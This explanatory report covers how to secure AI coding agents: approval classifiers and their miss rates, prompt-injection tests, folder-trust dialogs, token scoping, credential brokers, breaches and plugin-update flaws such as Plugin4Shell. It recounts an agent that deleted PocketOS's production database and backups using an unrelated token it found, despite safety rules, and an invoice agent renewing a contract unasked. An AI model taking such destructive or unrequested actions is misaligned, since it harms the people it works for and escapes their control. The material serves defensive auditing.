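In an automatic approval mode, a classifier, usually another model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code's version lets the agent read files and edit the project without this check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor injected text can influence the decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those.

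Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the mode:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, among 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

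The mode did much better than people in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested it with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

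Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. All 720 attempts against three Claude models in automatic mode failed, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no approval check, so the test shows little about how much the classifier adds. Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

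A separate stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced far worse figures. Its 128 scenarios varied how clearly the user wrote, how many objects the request could affect and how much harm could follow. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%). The test counted every action the agent took, but Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier, which may explain part of the gap. An auditor should therefore measure the error rate on the kinds of request the organisation makes.

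Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026) describes a similar mode, added to the Cursor coding agent in June, that runs allowlisted calls immediately, runs others in a sandbox where possible and sends the rest to a classifier. The changelog gives no error rates.

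### Rules for useful prompts

Prompts should be rare and limited to consequential actions. An agent shouldn't need approval to read a project file or to edit a file whose earlier version the user can restore. A sandbox can make many other prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's default rules for its classifier suggest which actions justify interrupting a person: destroying data or sending it out, weakening security settings, running untrusted code, and changing systems that other people share. Parkinson and colleagues add that approval decisions rarely take account of what the agent already holds. A request to contact a new server is more serious if the agent has just read private keys, and the prompt should include that information.

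The program has to ask before it acts because some actions, such as sending a key to another computer, cannot be undone. Programs can break this rule by accident, especially at start-up. According to an advisory republished by Miggo, a security company, a bug in Claude Code once let a project's code run before the user had accepted the opening dialog. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

A prompt should also show the resolved target (the actual file, server or account the action will reach), not just its label. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reported in July 2026 that six coding assistants could change files outside a project under misleading names. AWS, Google and Cursor have since fixed this, and Claude Code now warns about it. The user also needs to see the whole request. Since October 2026, Claude Code's permissions menu has not let users approve a previously blocked call unless they can read all of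 it, even if the terminal window is simply too short to show it.

Approval prompts should default to refusal, so that an accidental key press, a closed window or an expired timer counts as "no". Cursor changed its program in April 2026 so that a stray press of Enter could no longer skip an approval prompt. In November, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for an answer and lets the agent continue with other work.

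Each approval should apply to one action. Permission to delete one branch should not cover deleting another. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command. For hooks, Codex records a fingerprint of each definition the user approves and asks again if the definition changes, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). The fingerprint does not cover a script that the hook runs, so someone could change the script without triggering a new prompt.

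A prompt for deleting the developer's branch would break most of these rules if it only read "Allow this git command?" A better prompt would read "Delete the branch payments-old from the company's shared store? It contains 14 changes saved nowhere else", with "Refuse" selected by default and "Delete this branch once" as the alternative.

### Folder-trust dialogs

When a user first opens a project, many coding agents ask whether to trust the whole folder, which can include its own agent settings and MCP servers. In *TrustFall* (May 2026), Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, compared four command-line agents. In all four, accepting the dialog could start the project's servers immediately.

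| Agent | Did the dialog mention MCP servers? | Did it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's dialog disclosed more before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and let users trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. The replacement asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It said that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server could reach files far outside the folder.

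No dialog appears in an automated pipeline, where the agent may run on each proposed code change with no user present. Utevsky found that Claude Code started the project's servers without asking in this setting. An outsider who proposed a change could therefore supply a program that ran with access to the pipeline's credentials.

Some of this has changed, mainly for pipelines:

- **Claude Code** still had a trust dialog in November 2026. Anthropic's documentation, as of August, said that non-interactive runs skip the trust check.
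- **Gemini CLI** used to trust folders automatically in pipelines, according to a Google advisory republished by Miggo. Google's *Trusted Folders* now describes a run that stops with an error if the folder is untrusted, unless the operator overrides the check. The dialog also lists custom commands, hooks, skills and changed settings, and flags dangerous ones. However, the whole feature is off until the user enables it.
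- **Cursor CLI** has let administrators block non-interactive use across a team since June. Its changelog for April, before Utevsky's comparison, had already noted that project-level servers need approval.
- **Copilot CLI** still asked in August whether the user trusted the files in the folder. Squad's *Copilot CLI Non-Interactive MCP Trust Gate*, the documentation of a separate project that runs Copilot automatically, explains that since version 1.0.59 a project's MCP file loads only after the user trusts the folder. A non-interactive run cannot give that trust, so the servers stay off unless the operator passes their configuration explicitly.

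### Responsibility after a trust prompt

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report because, under its security model, a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's whole configuration, including its MCP servers, so anything that starts afterwards is working as designed. Anthropic gave Wiz a similar answer. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reported that Anthropic and Microsoft had also cited the trust prompt when declining reports from another company, Forever Security.

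Utevsky does not dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, but argues that users cannot give informed consent if the dialog leaves out what will run. He also points to an inconsistency. Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" selected, if a project's settings try to turn off permission prompts, but shows no further warning if those settings approve the project's own MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the program and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

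Gal Weizman of Forever Security raised a more practical objection, telling Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". His description fits Copilot CLI, which GitHub says ends the session if the user answers "no". It fits Gemini CLI less well, because that tool can continue in a restricted mode that ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before running any tool. Claude Code used to offer another middle option, which was to trust a folder without its MCP servers.

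Anthropic's position is reasonable to the extent that the user, not the vendor, chose the project. But a clearer dialog would not enable the user to judge a stranger's code. Datadog Security Labs notes that a reviewer has to find every hiding place in a project, because an attacker needs only one. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. For Claude Code, administrators can also block project-defined MCP servers through central settings that project files cannot override, so this protection does not depend on how each developer answers the dialog.

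## Issuing and limiting credentials

A developer can keep sensitive credentials away from an unfamiliar project only if she knows which ones her laptop holds. The co-founder of Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, argues in *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* that most teams count only the secrets they deliberately gave the agent and overlook the tools and browsers that are already logged in.

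### Credentials within the agent's reach

| Where | What is usually there | How the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys for AI models, database passwords | Commands normally inherit the variables of the program that starts them |
| Configuration files | Project secrets, cloud keys, private keys | Programs running under the user's account can usually open them |
| Logged-in command-line tools | Access to code hosting and cloud services | The agent runs the tool, and the tool supplies the login |
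| Browser sessions | Mail, administration pages, AI accounts | An agent that controls the user's browser acts inside those sessions |
| MCP servers | Keys for the services they connect to | The agent calls the server, and the server adds the key |

A logged-in tool or an MCP server lets the agent use a credential without reading it, so a search of the disk for secrets will miss some of the agent's access. For each credential, the auditor should record the issuer, the expiry date and how to revoke it, but never the secret itself, because someone could steal it from the inventory.

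Browser sessions belong on the list because a website gives the browser a token after login, and a thief who copies that token can often continue the session without a password. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, from the login company Okta, examined logs that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected machines and found thousands of unexpired session tokens, along with dozens of working API keys (fixed strings that identify a program to a service) in plain text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes a 2025 attack in which a tampered build tool made victims' own AI coding tools search for secrets.

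A sandbox that leaves these credentials readable protects the laptop but does little to protect the accounts they open. Suppose the laptop agent runs in a container that holds the developer's code-hosting token and can contact only the code host. The agent cannot access her mail or private keys, but it can still delete branches or publish private code, because both actions need only the token and a connection to the code host.

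### A token for domain names that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using a token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the data.

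No attacker was involved. In a post on X quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, Crane wrote that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token could access everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, but the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a request sent directly with a token took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests.

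### A separate identity for the agent

Railway's service treated the agent's request like one from any script with that token. If an agent has its own identity, services can give it fewer permissions than its user, log its actions separately and suspend it without locking the user out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends distinguishing the responsible user from the agent, the running program and the task.

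The service also needs to know whom the agent is working for. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account, has an extension for this called token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, defined in 2020. If the developer asks her agent to propose a change to one repository, the exchange can work like this:

1. The developer logs in, and the agent program receives a token that represents her, known as the subject token.
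2. The agent program obtains an actor token, which represents the agent itself.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and asks for permission to propose changes to that repository.
4. The server checks the tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token with a short life and only that permission.
5. The agent presents the new token to the code host, which can read from it that the agent is acting for the developer.

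This arrangement is delegation, but the standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the developer and the code host cannot tell her requests from the agent's. An auditor should therefore inspect the issued tokens, since a vendor's statement that it "supports token exchange" could mean either. The server's policy must also narrow the token's permissions, because the exchange doesn't do so by itself. Ideally, the policy grants only what both the user's own rights and the task allow.

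Sub-agents make the record harder to keep. A token can list earlier actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking such a list over several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar inconsistency across token formats. Both are draft proposals, so a company that uses several suppliers has to test whether each step preserves the agent's identity.

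Surapani and colleagues point to macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions, as one way to keep authority from growing along the delegation chain. The main agent could add a time limit and a single permitted address before passing the token to a sub-agent. This works only if the receiving service understands and enforces the restrictions.

### Narrow scope

A token's scope can limit the resources it reaches, the operations it allows and the services that accept it. Railway's tokens mainly limited the resources. The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, noted that even the narrowest type allowed any operation within one environment, so a token for changing production domain names could also delete production storage. Railway also had no read-only tokens, according to an August 2026 answer in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*.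 Choosing a narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

In Railway's October 2026 breach, an intruder obtained a credential meant only for completing software builds, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). An internal scheduling system also accepted the credential, which let the intruder read data from other builds, including some secrets. A token can name the service it is for, known as its audience, but this restriction works only if every other service refuses the token. Railway replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could reach.

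Users can also defeat narrow scopes by granting everything a program requests. Securonix (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, another hosting company, had given an AI office tool "Allow All" permissions through a work account. An attacker obtained the token from the tool's supplier, used it to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached some of Vercel's systems.

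A key that buys a service should have a spending limit as part of its scope. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves stole a key in March 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of credits before anyone noticed weeks later. The model developer had donated the credits, but a company with an ordinary account might have had to pay for them.

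### Short lifetime

If a thief is equally likely to steal a token at any moment of its life, the token has on average half its life left:

average time left = lifetime ÷ 2

A 90-day token has 45 days left on average, 8,640 times as long as the 7.5 minutes left on a 15-minute token. The potential damage may not fall by the same factor, because 7.5 minutes is long enough for 50 deletions like the one at PocketOS, at nine seconds each.

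Short lifetimes help most with forgotten tokens. If the PocketOS token had expired soon after its last use for domain names, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. The auditor should also look for refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens without another login. A 90-day refresh token that a thief can use is almost as useful to them as a stolen 90-day access token.

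The calculation assumes that the thief copies one token and leaves. An intruder who stays inside the agent program can keep getting new ones, up to 40 fifteen-minute tokens in ten hours. At 07:28, the intruder in Railway's breach first exploited the flaw that exposed the build credential. An alert reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway replaced the credential at 17:28. A 15-minute credential would have expired more than six hours before the alert, but the intruder could probably have taken the next one while the flaw remained open.

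A credential's scope matters as much as its lifetime. A single token for a whole account exposes everything in it, which is more than forty successive tokens for one repository would expose.

Very short token lifetimes also cause problems. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may expire halfway through a job or remain valid after the job is finished. If the program asks users to log in again each time, they become fatigued, as they do with approval prompts. A designer can avoid this by letting the program renew the token automatically, but only until the task ends.

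### Binding a token to one client

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A sender-bound token also requires proof that the request comes from the client that received it. OAuth has a standard method for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession:

1. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share.
2. When the client requests a token, the authorisation server ties the token to the public key.
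3. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the address and the time.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and otherwise refuses the request.

A thief who copies only a key-bound token cannot produce the signature needed to use it. If the private key is in a file beside the token, the thief can copy both. A security chip or a separate process can hold the key and produce signatures without releasing it. Malicious code on the same machine may still be able to request signatures, so binding mainly prevents use of the token on other machines. It does not stop an agent from misusing its own token.

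### Credential brokers

With a credential broker, the agent sends its request without the secret. The broker identifies the agent, checks the request against its rules, adds the secret and forwards the request to the service. The broker's rules can be stricter than the service's own. PocketOS could have put a broker in front of Railway that accepted only requests about domain names, even though Railway didn't offer a token with that restriction.

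The broker has to run outside the agent's account, or the agent may be able to read the broker's stored credentials. It also has to recognise the agent, which seems to require another credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. They propose an initial credential that proves only which program is running. The broker then grants authority for an action after checking the user, the policy and the request. A hijacked agent can still ask for anything the broker's rules permit, so a broker with loose rules becomes a confused deputy.

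### The OpenCode Console breach

A broker that holds many customers' secrets is also an attractive target. OpenCode is a coding agent whose separate online service, Console, let teams share access to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) explains that Console stored each team's provider keys and used them on members' behalf, so members never saw the keys.

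On 17 October 2026, OpenCode confirmed a breach from the previous night. An intruder had entered an old system that the company was shutting down, and may have obtained the stored keys. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and that all the affected users had linked outside providers. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security described the target to Infosecurity Magazine as a system behind a "hosted key proxy". Cohen's company had separately reported a flaw in OpenCode's software, which the developers fixed without an advisory.

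Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* cites three users who reported unexpected charges of about $450, more than $700 and $1,700. OpenCode had not said how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted. It blamed a large-scale distillation attack, an attempt to train one AI model on another's answers. According to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, some experts questioned that description because nobody had shown that the stolen keys were used for this. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned credits.

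Two hosting platforms had similar breaches within about two months. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) records that a breach at Zeabur in August exposed customers' AI keys. In Railway's October breach, the intruder obtained secrets from at most about 100,000 workspaces, and Cooper and colleagues believe the intruder was after AI provider credentials.

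These cases are a strong argument against pooling long-lived keys, but Okta's data from infected machines shows that giving every team member a copy isn't safe either. A theft from one laptop usually exposes one person's keys, while a theft from a shared store can expose thousands of customers at once. A broker should therefore store as few long-lived keys as possible, restrict each to one project with a spending limit, and delete them from any system it is retiring. OpenAI's guide recommends workload identity federation where services support it. The service then accepts short-lived proof of which program is running, so the broker doesn't hold a permanent key that could be stolen.

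### Fast revocation

Deleting a key from Console did not disable it. Clubic points out that the provider continues to accept the key until someone revokes it there. Creating a replacement may not disable the old one either. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) warns customers of the database company Prisma that a new connection string leaves the old one working.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Safeguard told Console users to create restricted replacement keys, revoke the old keys, and then test that the provider rejected the old ones. This order avoids an interruption but gives a thief more time to use the old keys. If unexplained charges are already appearing, revoking first is usually better.

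With agents, responders have to stop the program as well as revoke its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A broker can refuse to issue new tokens, but those it has already issued may work until they expire. A company should therefore practise revocation on a harmless agent and measure how long each service keeps accepting its tokens.

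Surapani and colleagues suggest revoking an agent's authority on set dates and after events such as a task ending, an administrator removing a tool or a monitor detecting prompt injection. They also recommend a suspended state, in which the agent cannot act but its identity and records remain available to investigators.

### Why a valid credential is not authorisation

An agent with a narrow, short-lived token in its own name may still do something nobody asked for. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, a task nobody gave the agent.

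The payment service can verify the agent's identity and its permission to pay, but it cannot determine from these what the user wanted. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about OAuth scopes such as "email.send", which do not specify the recipient, content or task. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can attach transaction details such as the payee and amount. However, a person or program still has to convert the user's plain-language request into those details, and if the model does it, prompt injection can influence the result.

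According to Surapani and colleagues, a check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one at the service is harder to bypass but often has only the credential to go on. They suggest matching the checks to the risk. A narrow token and a log are enough for low-risk reading. For medium-risk operations, the service or a gateway should check both the agent and the user. Payments, deletions and permission changes should need fresh approval from a person. Under that rule, the invoice agent could read invoices by itself but would have to ask before paying one or renewing the subscription.

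## Controlling updates and plugins

An audit describes one version of a program. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.179* (2026) dates version 2.1.179 to 16 June 2026, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) first recorded version 2.1.326 on 17 November. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, it released 147 versions in 154 days, almost one a day. At that rate, an audit report that took two weeks to write would be about 13 versions out of date when delivered.

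### Why an audit expires

Programmers usually change only the last part of a version number for small repairs, but an auditor can't rely on that. Claude Code 2.1.51, for example, added a remote-control command, according to changelogs-info's *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). The changelog for an August release of OpenAI's Codex had a single line about safer defaults and clearer permission changes, but *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) counts six code changes in that release that tightened isolation and permissions. These changes made Codex safer, but a reader of the changelog could not have known how much of an earlier audit still applied.

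Functions can also appear and disappear between audits. claudekit, an independent digest of Claude Code releases, records that versions 2.1.126 to 2.1.128 automatically asked a company's gateway, the server that relays its requests to a model, for a list of models. Version 2.1.129 made the request optional. An auditor who examined only the versions just before and just after those three would have missed the automatic request.

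A program's behaviour can change without a new version. Many programs fetch settings from a server, and a setting can switch on code already in the installed files. The server can also send different settings to different users, so two laptops with the same version may behave differently. Claude Code can receive an organisation's settings remotely. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.80*, NewReleases' copy of Anthropic's release notes, reports a fault in which the program failed to apply some of the organisation's rules at start-up, including the default permission mode, if it had saved remote settings from an earlier session.

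An audit record should therefore include the settings the program received as well as its version number. The auditor should also treat whoever controls the settings server as an update controller, even if they can only switch existing functions on and off.

### Automatic updates and the alternatives

Automatic updates fix known flaws quickly, even for users who never hear of them. When AWS fixed its part of the GhostApproval flaw, most customers didn't need to do anything because the affected component updates itself, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers*. People who update manually have to find out that a fix exists, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the same announcement.

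Whoever controls a program's updates can act as the developer if the program also runs commands and has a stored token. Ordinary releases can also widen an agent's power. According to a warning in Anthropic's changelog, gateways using a certain policy mode will provide more MCP servers after one upgrade than before. Another change makes unattended sessions reload some add-ons whenever their files change, unless someone turns this off.

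A vendor can reduce the risk with a staged release, which sends a new version to a small share of users first. If the vendor sends a faulty version to 1% of 100,000 users and then stops, the fault reaches 1,000 of them. Staged releases catch crashes well, because people report them, but they are poor at catching a function that runs without users noticing. They offer no protection against a dishonest vendor, because the vendor controls the stages.

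Customers can add their own delay, perhaps a week, before installing an update, so that others have time to find faults. The delay helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. If every customer waited and nobody examined it, a hidden function would still be installed a week later.

A delay on updates also needs an exception for security fixes, because attackers may already be using the flaws being fixed. The company then has to identify which releases contain security fixes and check that they do, since a hostile release could also be labeled a security fix.

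Administrators of managed fleets can allow only reviewed versions. claudekit reports that Claude Code 2.1.163 introduced settings for a minimum and a maximum version, and that the program refuses to start outside the range. Administrators can use the maximum to block unreviewed versions and the minimum to block old ones with known flaws. They have to keep raising both limits, or the fleet will stay on a version with flaws that the vendor has since fixed.

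Such rules can fail without warning. claudekit also lists a fault in which one invalid entry in the managed settings silently disabled enforcement of the rest. An administrator should test the version range by trying to start a version outside it. OpenAI's Codex 0.147.0 handles a related problem more safely. It denies network access if it cannot update its policy, according to release notes reproduced by NewReleases.

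### How The Update Framework works

A program that installs updates has to check that a file on a download server is the one the vendor intended and that it is current. The Update Framework is an open specification for these checks. It is designed for the possibility that an attacker takes over the download server and steals some of the vendor's signing keys.

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The Update Framework divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

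| Role | What it signs | Where the vendor usually keeps its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline |
| Targets | The size and fingerprint of every file that users may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current targets lists | On a server |
| Timestamp | A pointer to the current snapshot, with a short expiry date | On a server |

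A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is impractical.

The updater on the user's computer starts with a trusted copy of the root list, which came with the program, and then works through the roles:

1. It looks for a newer root list, and accepts one only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it.
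2. It fetches the timestamp, checks the signature and expiry date, and refuses a timestamp older than the last one it accepted.
3. It fetches the snapshot and checks that it is the one the timestamp points to.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks that its version matches the snapshot.
5. It downloads the program file, calculates its fingerprint and size, and refuses to install it unless both match the targets list.

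In a rollback attack, someone offers the updater an old version with a known flaw. The old version has a genuine signature, so checking signatures alone would not stop the attack. The updater stops it by recording the version numbers it has accepted and rejecting any version older than the latest of them.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting old update information so that the user never learns of a fix. Timestamps that expire quickly expose this. If they last a day and the updater can't get a new one, it can warn the user that something is wrong, but it can't obtain the fix.

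A mix-and-match attack combines files that are all genuine but come from different releases, such as a new program with an old, vulnerable library. The snapshot prevents this by specifying which versions belong together.

Separate roles also limit what a stolen key can do. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hold updates back, but cannot make users install a new program, because that needs the targets keys. For the most important roles, a vendor can demand a threshold of signatures, such as any three out of five. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year. With one key, the attacker's chance of being able to sign is 5%. With three out of five, it is:

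10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The vendor can also lose two keys and still release updates. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they aren't if all five keys are on one server. Key storage matters for the same reason. According to the Codex 0.147.0 notes, OpenAI's macOS release process no longer exports private signing keys and now uses Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing keys.

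### What a signature cannot show

None of these checks protects users from the signer. If a vendor decides to add an undisclosed function, its staff will sign the release and every check will pass. The checks will also pass if an intruder alters the code before the vendor signs it. Requiring several signers helps against one dishonest employee, provided the others examine what they sign, but not against a decision by the company.

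A signature doesn't protect customers from the signer, so someone else has to check the release. A customer can review a release, record its fingerprint and install only the file that matches it. A public, append-only log of releases helps reveal whether one customer received a different file from everyone else. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, outsiders can also build the program themselves and compare the result with the vendor's file, but someone still has to read the code to check that it is safe.

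Signatures on program files also do not cover server-side settings. A designer can sign the settings file through the same system. This prevents an intruder on the settings server from changing the file, but not the vendor.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugins increase the number of parties who control updates. A plugin is an installable package that extends an agent, and its author may have no connection with the agent's vendor. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common format that can combine skills and MCP servers in one plugin, so an update can add a helper program as well as new instructions.

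Users often get plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that records where to fetch each one. To keep a reviewed plugin from changing, the catalogue can pin it to one commit, a saved state of the project with its own fingerprint. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. The agents lacked a check like the fingerprint check in step 5 above. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is to compare the installed commit with the pin and stop if they differ.

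Background updates made the flaw worse. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that background updates are on by default in Claude Code and Codex. When a marketplace moved a pin to a newly reviewed commit, the agent fetched the plugin again, so the substitution could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any further action on their part.

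| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix by 21 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it was retiring the program and would not fix it |

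GitHub replied that its hosting platform blocks the repository set-up that the attack on Copilot needs. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Both statements can be true, and a company that allows only plugins hosted on GitHub is much less exposed to this flaw in Copilot. AIR notes that the restriction would not protect Gemini CLI, whose version of the flaw works differently.

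Google advised users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. However, in May it had told paying organisations that it would continue to support Gemini CLI with new models and "other updates" (FOSS Force, 2026). Those customers could reasonably have expected the updates to include a security fix.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. An attacker also needs control of a plugin's repository, but AIR's earlier research reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills in active use, affecting 134,000 agents.

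Disclosure was uneven too. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that the Codex changelog named the new check, while none of the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned it. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* reproduces those notes, which describe ordinary repairs such as a fix for mouse-wheel scrolling. A company that delayed all updates except security fixes would have had no reason to install this one early. Release notes can also omit new functions, as with the Claude Code markers discussed in the next section.

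An administrator can limit who chooses plugins and where they come from. Copilot CLI includes two marketplaces by default, and GitHub lets enterprise administrators install further plugins automatically for all users. According to GitHub's *CLI plugin reference*, users cannot disable a plugin set by central policy or change its source. This stops a user from switching to an unreviewed source, but it also gives the administrator's account power over every machine. Rules have to apply whenever a user finds, installs, enables or updates a plugin, and Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* lists a fix that makes its coding agent enforce plugin policy at each of these stages.

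### A fix that scanners could not see

Companies often rely on scanners that compare installed software with databases of known flaws. Most entries have a CVE number, a public identifier that lets different tools refer to the same flaw. If nobody requests a number or publishes an advisory, the scanner has no entry to match against the installed software.

At the end of August 2026, researchers at Pillar Security privately reported a flaw in OpenCode, the coding agent whose online service was breached separately in October. The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows, including its Linux environment. It let a hostile MCP server run code on a developer's computer while the agent was logging in to the server. OpenCode had broken the rule that text from an untrusted source must never reach a shell as part of a command.

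Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", the set of dangers it undertakes to defend against. It still fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, with no CVE number or advisory, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Pillar rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and published its findings on 19 October. A vendor may hold users responsible for the servers they connect to, but those users then need to know what a malicious server can do.

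Without a CVE identifier for the flaw fixed in OpenCode 1.18.33, scanners did not flag version 1.18.32 as unsafe. An earlier OpenCode flaw was easier to detect because it had an identifier. Until January, the program automatically started a local server that accepted commands without authentication. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) lists this flaw as one that GitLab's scanner can detect, and NIST's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) is an official record of it. Vladimir Panteleev, a researcher quoted in Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*, said the developers had quietly patched this flaw too. After their first fix, the server still started automatically without telling users. Version 1.1.10 turned it off by default.

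The dates of the two silent fixes allow a comparison of update policies:

| Policy | Claude Code's Plugin4Shell fix arrives | OpenCode's fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Update at once | 16 June | 28 September |
| Update after seven days | 23 June | 5 October |
| Update when someone announces a flaw | 17 September | 19 October |

A company that delayed updates by seven days would have received both fixes well before the researchers published. Waiting for an announcement would have left the OpenCode flaw open for 21 days and the Claude Code flaw open for 93, and attackers would have read the announcement the same day as defenders. A company should therefore set a maximum delay for every release, whether or not the vendor calls it a security fix.

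### When to audit again

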